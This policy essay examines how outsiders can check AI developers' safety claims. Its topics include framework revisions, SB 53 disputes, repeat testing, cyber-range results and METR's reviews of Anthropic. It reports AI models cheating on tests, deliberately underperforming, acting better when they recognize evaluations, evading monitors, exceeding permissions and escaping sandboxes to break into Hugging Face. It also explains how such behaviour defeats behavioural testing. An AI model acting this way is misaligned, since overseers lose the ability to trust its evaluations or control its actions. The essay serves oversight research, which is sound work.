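Researchers have also scored safety frameworks, but most scores describe a framework at a single point in time, and companies keep revising their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, promise by promise. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act, or how firmly the company was committed. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of the revision would learn that the promise had changed, and in which direction.

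Companies published explanations for eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. Readers couldn't have identified 64% of those changes from the explanations. For about half of these, the company mentioned the general type of promise but didn't make clear what had happened to it. It didn't mention the rest at all.

| Framework revision | Material changes | Not clearly identified | Not mentioned at all |
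|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No explanation published | No explanation published |

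When companies changed an existing promise, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. They failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a promise. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It later replaced this with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

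SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, but their explanations don't seem to have become clearer since it took effect. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before 2026 and 67% in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed, so there is little reason to expect much improvement.

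Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would take them very little effort, since software can mark the differences between two documents in seconds. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but not of its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

The exact percentages depend on many judgements about wording. Claude models, made by Anthropic, did the first round of classification, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person classified the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 promises, they put the share of unidentified changes at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's final classification. The method also counts a small wording change the same as the loss of a major commitment. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the overall figure fell from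 64% to 49%.

### Releases that seemed to break a company's rules

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compares developers' promises with what they release. Gallagher describes several of the project's cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It finished a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline under the commitments that companies made in Seoul. The new framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

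Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. This is a good objection to xAI's explanation, but outsiders could raise it only because xAI had set a numerical limit and published the score. If xAI had only promised to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", nobody could have shown that the score conflicted with the promise.

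Google's case is less clear. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that additional evaluations by Google had confirmed it was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update. If so, people used the model for a week before Google published a safety report on it. Outsiders can't confirm this or judge whether the additional evaluations were adequate.

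Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic changed its rules rather than breaking them. It published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. Anthropic has since revised the framework several times, and Zhu found that it had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the company's list of changes against them.

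In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary policy's promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account is still valuable evidence about self-reporting, because an insider confirmed that the company had a strong motive to conclude that its systems lacked those capabilities.

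### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, its first model with that rating. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was so capable, but it couldn't rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. In one evaluation, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had completed eight.

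OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, links a High cybersecurity rating to special safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The system card described several protections against human hackers, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring users' conversations. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards, which would break the law because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

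OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the watchdog had misread it. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that it had clarified this in the system card. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. It was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

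OpenAI's rule makes some sense, because a model that needs frequent human help is less likely to carry out a long attack by itself. But the company clarified the rule in a document it released with the model, when it already knew which reading would suit it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the original wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

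OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the model's abilities inconsistently. It applied cybersecurity safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on indirect tests to conclude that the model didn't need the extra safeguards. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

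Some evidence in OpenAI's own system card makes its position harder to accept. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that the model was much better at sabotage than earlier models and sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, although it rarely acted deceptively overall. This evidence does not prove that the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards, but it suggests that OpenAI should have explained its conclusion more fully.

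The watchdog found the apparent contradiction within days, using only public documents. Settling the dispute would take OpenAI's full test results and evidence of what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since acted against OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. His office subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November. The suit relies on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026),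 which is far below SB 53's maximum fine. The state also wants court orders to stop the alleged practices. Those orders could matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. These are still allegations, but the lawsuit may let the state obtain internal records that the Midas Project could not see.

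### Ratings missing from later system cards

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said it would assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier from one to three.

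The Midas Project then looked for these ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and found none, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had given Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". But the Midas Project says that this framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's models had demonstrated at Hugging Face in July.

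This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see whether a system card includes the ratings. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, and a court might have to decide whether the law also required it to publish them. Even if OpenAI didn't break the law, it didn't publish the ratings that its new framework had led readers to expect.

### What the documents leave out

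Xinhua reports that, according to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Someone who relied on OpenAI's publications would therefore have known of about a third of the incidents at most. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an incident, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without a description of each one.

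Even the subpoenas may not have revealed everything. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that, according to the state, OpenAI answered them mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Other developers may also have unpublished incidents, including developers that have published none. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

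Studies that only check whether a document exists can miss even more. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had posted a short, general description, and Google a brief statement covering all its generative AI services. Both would pass such a check, but readers would learn little from either about the data used to train a particular model.

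More detailed checklists have a different weakness, because they may reward companies for writing more. A developer might earn a point for describing how it ran a biology test, even if the test was too easy to reveal a danger. Length isn't a reliable sign of clarity either. In Zhu's study of eight framework revisions, longer explanations were only slightly better at identifying changes, while explanations that listed more separate changes did noticeably better, though the sample is too small to be sure.

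Regulators should therefore be careful about attaching rewards or penalties to transparency scores, because doing so could make the scores less reliable, as happened with European carmakers' fuel figures. If a high score brought lighter inspections, developers would have a strong reason to write whatever earned points.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic about published reports. It acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but argues that developers have only a weak incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims prove false. The written record did help the Midas Project challenge OpenAI. But regulators can use a false statement only if they find out that it is false, and California began investigating OpenAI's lost agents only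 after Hugging Face had caught some of them breaking in.

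## Repeating AI developers' tests

An outsider who doubts a developer's published result can run the test again. In 2026, independent tests of OpenAI's latest models were mostly consistent with the company's own ratings, although the testers depended on OpenAI for access and sometimes for data. A repeated test can expose a false score or favorable settings, but it is much less useful for detecting whether a model behaves well only when the situation looks like a test.

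### How the number of tries changes a result

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of tries, and its developer must add safeguards if the success rate is above 50%. If the developer counts each try separately, the model scores 10% and the developer doesn't have to add safeguards. If the developer gives the same model ten independent tries and counts one or more successes as a success, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which is above the threshold. With 50 tries, the chance is 99.5%.

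How many tries a test should allow depends on the danger. Someone using a model to write malicious code can run the code, see it fail and ask again, so ten tries may be too few. Someone growing a virus might need weeks to find out whether one answer worked, so the single-try score is more relevant.

The calculation also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. A score of 10% could instead mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case extra tries wouldn't help. Outsiders need the result of each try to tell the difference.

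Honest testers can also disagree because they run a test too few times. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a tester who tries ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no successes and may conclude that the model can't do the task. It takes 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which is a lot when a single try lasts several hours.

### Britain's tests of hacking ability

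The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI reported that three of the model's ten runs succeeded. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version with the same name succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The later version also solved an industrial range that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of improvement.

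AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about 5% of the time.

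The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't switch these off, so the test depended on OpenAI's cooperation. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

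The result fits OpenAI's own "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says a model can reach this tier if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability, but it was one simulated network, so it can't show what the models would do against many real systems.

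*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, has more evidence from challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Irregular also reported that Astra solved 20 of 22 narrower tasks "at least once". Under that scoring rule, the 10% model above would probably count as successful too.

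These tests all indicate that Astra is far more capable than its predecessor. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already given the model an alarming rating in September, and a developer gains little with regulators by exaggerating a danger. Repeating tests of models that a developer has rated as less dangerous is a better check on self-reports.

### METR's three answers for one model

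METR did this in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's unedited written reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time.

The model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the tests or breaking their rules, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) explained that the result depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

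| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below the High tier as well, which is a stronger claim. METR's findings are compatible with OpenAI's rating but provide little independent confirmation of it.

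OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said the company's review was meant to protect confidential information and hadn't changed any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

Better access wouldn't have settled how to score cheating. This problem may get worse, because the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

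### American tests that outsiders can't see

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre could download the models and run them without the company's help. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

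The public knows much less about how the government tests American models. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't publish it. The White House later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

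Secret government tests may still help officials decide what to ask a developer. But outsiders can't tell whether the government's results agree with the developer's or whether officials have overlooked a disagreement.

### Choosing which score to publish

Two accurate scores for what seems to be the same model can differ widely. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, tried the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different set of problems, and it had since changed the model. Its original chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's, so the disagreement wasn't evidence that OpenAI had invented its result. But anyone who remembered only the headline figure would have expected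 too much of the released model.

The gap was even larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles. The foundation that runs the test recorded 62.7% with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a different setup called a provider adapter, according to an October report in EconoTimes. OpenAI advertised the higher figure in *GPT-6 Astra*.

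On a safety test, by contrast, a developer would be tempted to report the lower score. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and the threshold were 80%, a developer would prefer to publish the 62.7% result. Regulators should care more about the 99.9% result, because a determined criminal would look for the setup that works best.

A company can also run the same test repeatedly and choose which result to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticized Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, for letting some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, and the scores differed by 17 points by chance. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study and said that new votes after a model's release reduce any advantage from private testing.

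The same trick would work with a test of biological risk. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, but results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of four points. A developer that ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest score would report about 54% on average. An outsider who repeated the test once would probably get a higher score, but couldn't tell whether the developer had hidden nine results or had an unusual run. Requiring developers to register each run before starting it would make results harder to hide.

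An exact repeat also reproduces a test's weaknesses. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have come across some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026. An outsider who reran the original test would also have got 100%, without learning whether the model was skilled or had seen the flaws in training.

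A developer's first result is sometimes wrong. Nineteen days after releasing Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the card's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had configured the test incorrectly. Outside testers are well placed to find this kind of mistake if the developer publishes the full settings.

### When a model recognizes a test

Developers notice evaluation awareness most easily when a model mentions a possible test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark report this, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026).

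A model's written reasoning reveals only some of the cases in which it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned a possible test 0.8% of the time, but its internal activity contained signs of that belief 6.5% of the time. In another analysis, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time even though the model never mentioned a test. A low rate in the written reasoning therefore isn't very reassuring, although the figures come from different methods and can't be read as a trend.

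Apollo and OpenAI also tested whether the belief affects behaviour. They edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed the model's remarks about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The original test had therefore considerably understated how often the model acted covertly when it didn't suspect a test.

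If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, repeating the test doesn't correct the result, because the second tester is studying the same model. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of ordinary tasks but only 5% of tasks it takes to be tests, and it recognizes half of all tests. The developer would measure a rate of 12.5%, and so would an honest outsider using similar tests. Running 10,000 more tries would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be below the 20% rate in ordinary tasks.

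Evaluation awareness can arise without any engineer intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests. Developers train models to work out what situation they are in because this helps with ordinary tasks, and the same skill can help a model recognize a test.

More realistic tests could help, as road tests did with diesel cars. Researchers can also alter a model's internal signals. Anthropic suppressed those linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outsiders who can only send questions and read answers can't repeat that experiment.

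Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to get the same access as a developer's own testers, including the model's unedited reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with weaker safeguards. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule. Its argument is still sound, because outside evaluators can't check a conclusion that the developer reached with better tools than they have.

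These results can be hard to interpret, as they were for GPT-6 Astra. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That could be a real improvement, but Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that Astra is also very good at recognizing evaluations and might be behaving well in order to pass. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the lack of failures in its tests didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

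OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, which resemble real work more closely than an invented dilemma does. Its monitoring system flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged Sol. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to, and was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The lower rate could therefore mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more.

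METR had described this problem two months earlier. It found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed the cheating and told METR about it. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Can tests of behaviour show that a model is safe?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this problem can't be solved as long as testers look only at what a model does. Their main concern is hidden objectives, which are goals a model pursues while appearing to follow instructions. A model that conceals its objective in every test produces the same results as a model that has no hidden objective, so testers can't tell the two apart, even from a perfect record.

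They don't object to all testing. Observing a model's behaviour is enough to show that it has an ability. AISI's work is a good example, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network 12 times. Behavioural testing is also adequate for many narrow claims, such as a limit on how often a model makes biased decisions, but it is difficult to prove this way that something is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu are right that such tests can't verify the absence of a hidden objective, but a pass still provides some evidence unless a model with a hidden objective would always pass. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If such a model would pass every time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If it would fail half the time, a pass cuts the chance to about 5%. But nobody knows how often a deceptive model would fail, so nobody can calculate how much a pass should reassure a regulator.

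Seth and Sankarapu's claim about the law is less convincing. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concluded that many presume evidence that outsiders can't currently obtain, with California's SB 53 among the worst cases. But SB 53 requires a company to describe and follow its own approach to these risks, not to prove that its model has no hidden objective. The criticism fits the EU better, since signatories of its Code of Practice must argue that the risk of losing control of a model is acceptable. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 texts directly.

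One reply is that regulators accept incomplete evidence in other fields, including aviation and medical devices, and that better tests and a careful written argument should be enough for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know much more about how planes and medical devices fail than anyone knows about how AI models fail. That seems right, although the 737 MAX crashes suggest that even well-understood machines can fail because of a wrong assumption about people.

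Supporters of AI control reply that developers should assume a model may have bad motives and should limit the damage it can do, for example by requiring a person to approve any connection to the internet. A regulator would then check the restrictions, which is easier than checking the model's motives. Seth and Sankarapu respond that this works only while the restrictions hold. That is a serious concern, since OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox in July, but a regulator could at least test a sandbox with methods security engineers already use.

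Seth and Sankarapu's own remedy is to look inside the model. To support a claim that it refuses to help with biological weapons, a developer would provide three kinds of evidence:

- A simple classifier, called a linear probe, would predict from the model's internal activity whether a request should trigger a refusal.
- The developer would disable the parts of the model that seem to produce refusals and show that it then refuses less often.
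- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show that the training had created this mechanism.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. An outside verifier would then repeat all three checks with a fixed amount of computing power and publish the outcome even if the checks failed.

In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Probes this accurate would still produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

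Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that these checks might create a new kind of false confidence. A probe can give the same result every time without measuring what its designers think it measures, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. Using three different checks makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. They want a voluntary trial before any legal requirement, and they say if the trial fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. That order is sensible, because a law requiring today's methods might lock in ones that don't work.

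### Proving that a test took place

Even a simple repeat test requires some trust. The developer may not want to hand over its model's weights, the evaluator may not want to reveal its questions, and a regulator may wonder whether the tested model is the one on sale. Secure hardware can help with all three problems. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change without detection. A test would go roughly as follows:

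1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight.
2. The evaluator does the same for the questions and the scoring software.
3. The enclave loads the model and the test, checks both fingerprints and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a certificate that links the score to both fingerprints.
5. The regulator checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with that of the version on sale.

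Researchers have built small versions of this. Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave that hid the model from the tester and the questions from the model's developer. In a 2024 study of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the secure mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. But the largest models run on many chips at once, which is harder to secure. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can now handle their simpler checks on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not full checks on models with 405 billion or more.

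A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer produces a short proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took less than 15 minutes to produce a proof of under 200 kilobytes for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a 200-question test would take 50 hours, and a frontier model giving long answers would need far more computing power. Enclaves are therefore more practical for now, although people must trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection against physical tampering.

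Either method would make it very hard for a developer to report 54% when the model scored 66%, but neither would reveal a second test that the developer ran elsewhere and did not report, unless the law required developers to register every test. The fingerprint also covers only what the developer includes in it, so a certificate for the model alone would no longer describe the product if the developer later gave the model web access or removed a safety filter.

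A certificate also cannot show that the test was a good one. The developer in the virus example could run its 200 multiple-choice questions in an enclave, allow one attempt at each, and receive a valid certificate for 54%. The regulator could be sure of the score but would still have to find out whether the model could help an amateur grow a virus.

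## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

An outside reviewer working inside an AI company can look for results missing from the company's reports and question the people who ran the tests. Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to confidential material. It has repeatedly agreed with the company that the risks were low, but it has also found weak arguments, a miscounted survey answer and, in the August 2026 report, a public statement that sounded more certain than the private version. Anthropic didn't have to allow these reviews, and in the latest ones it could remove evidence from what METR published.

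### METR's early reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act autonomously in ways that later led to catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to determine that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement depended on, followed up in writing and in interviews, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

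METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly about the model's written reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought a simple bad motive might never appear in the written reasoning. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, so the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence.

The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR compared the redacted and unredacted texts and judged the redactions small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it was withholding about the differences between its models.

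METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked reliably against a developer that tried to game the review. Nearly all the confidential evidence came from Anthropic, which could have left out a file or given a misleading answer. The review is good evidence that Anthropic's argument followed from its records, but weaker evidence that the records were complete.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. Anthropic sent METR a revised version three weeks after the first, so METR published a review of each and listed the differences. Publishing both reviews is useful because readers who saw only the corrected report might assume it had been sound from the start.

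METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

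METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A regulator that checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would have missed the poor argument behind it, and the same argument might fail with a more capable model. METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which was the main point in dispute six months later.

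### Two versions of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. AI also has to be a plausible cause, so progress from buying more computing power doesn't count.

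In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

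If the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough for readers to ignore it. The public wording was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it was misleading because it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

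METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These conclusions are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. For example, a model could double the pace of research while people still chose the experiments and checked the results.

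Anthropic's position soon changed. At the start of November, in the filing for its planned share sale, it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The August statement may still have been right at the time, because the company's models had improved since then. But for almost three months, anyone who relied on the public report had the impression that the threshold was further away than Anthropic privately thought it might be.

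### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

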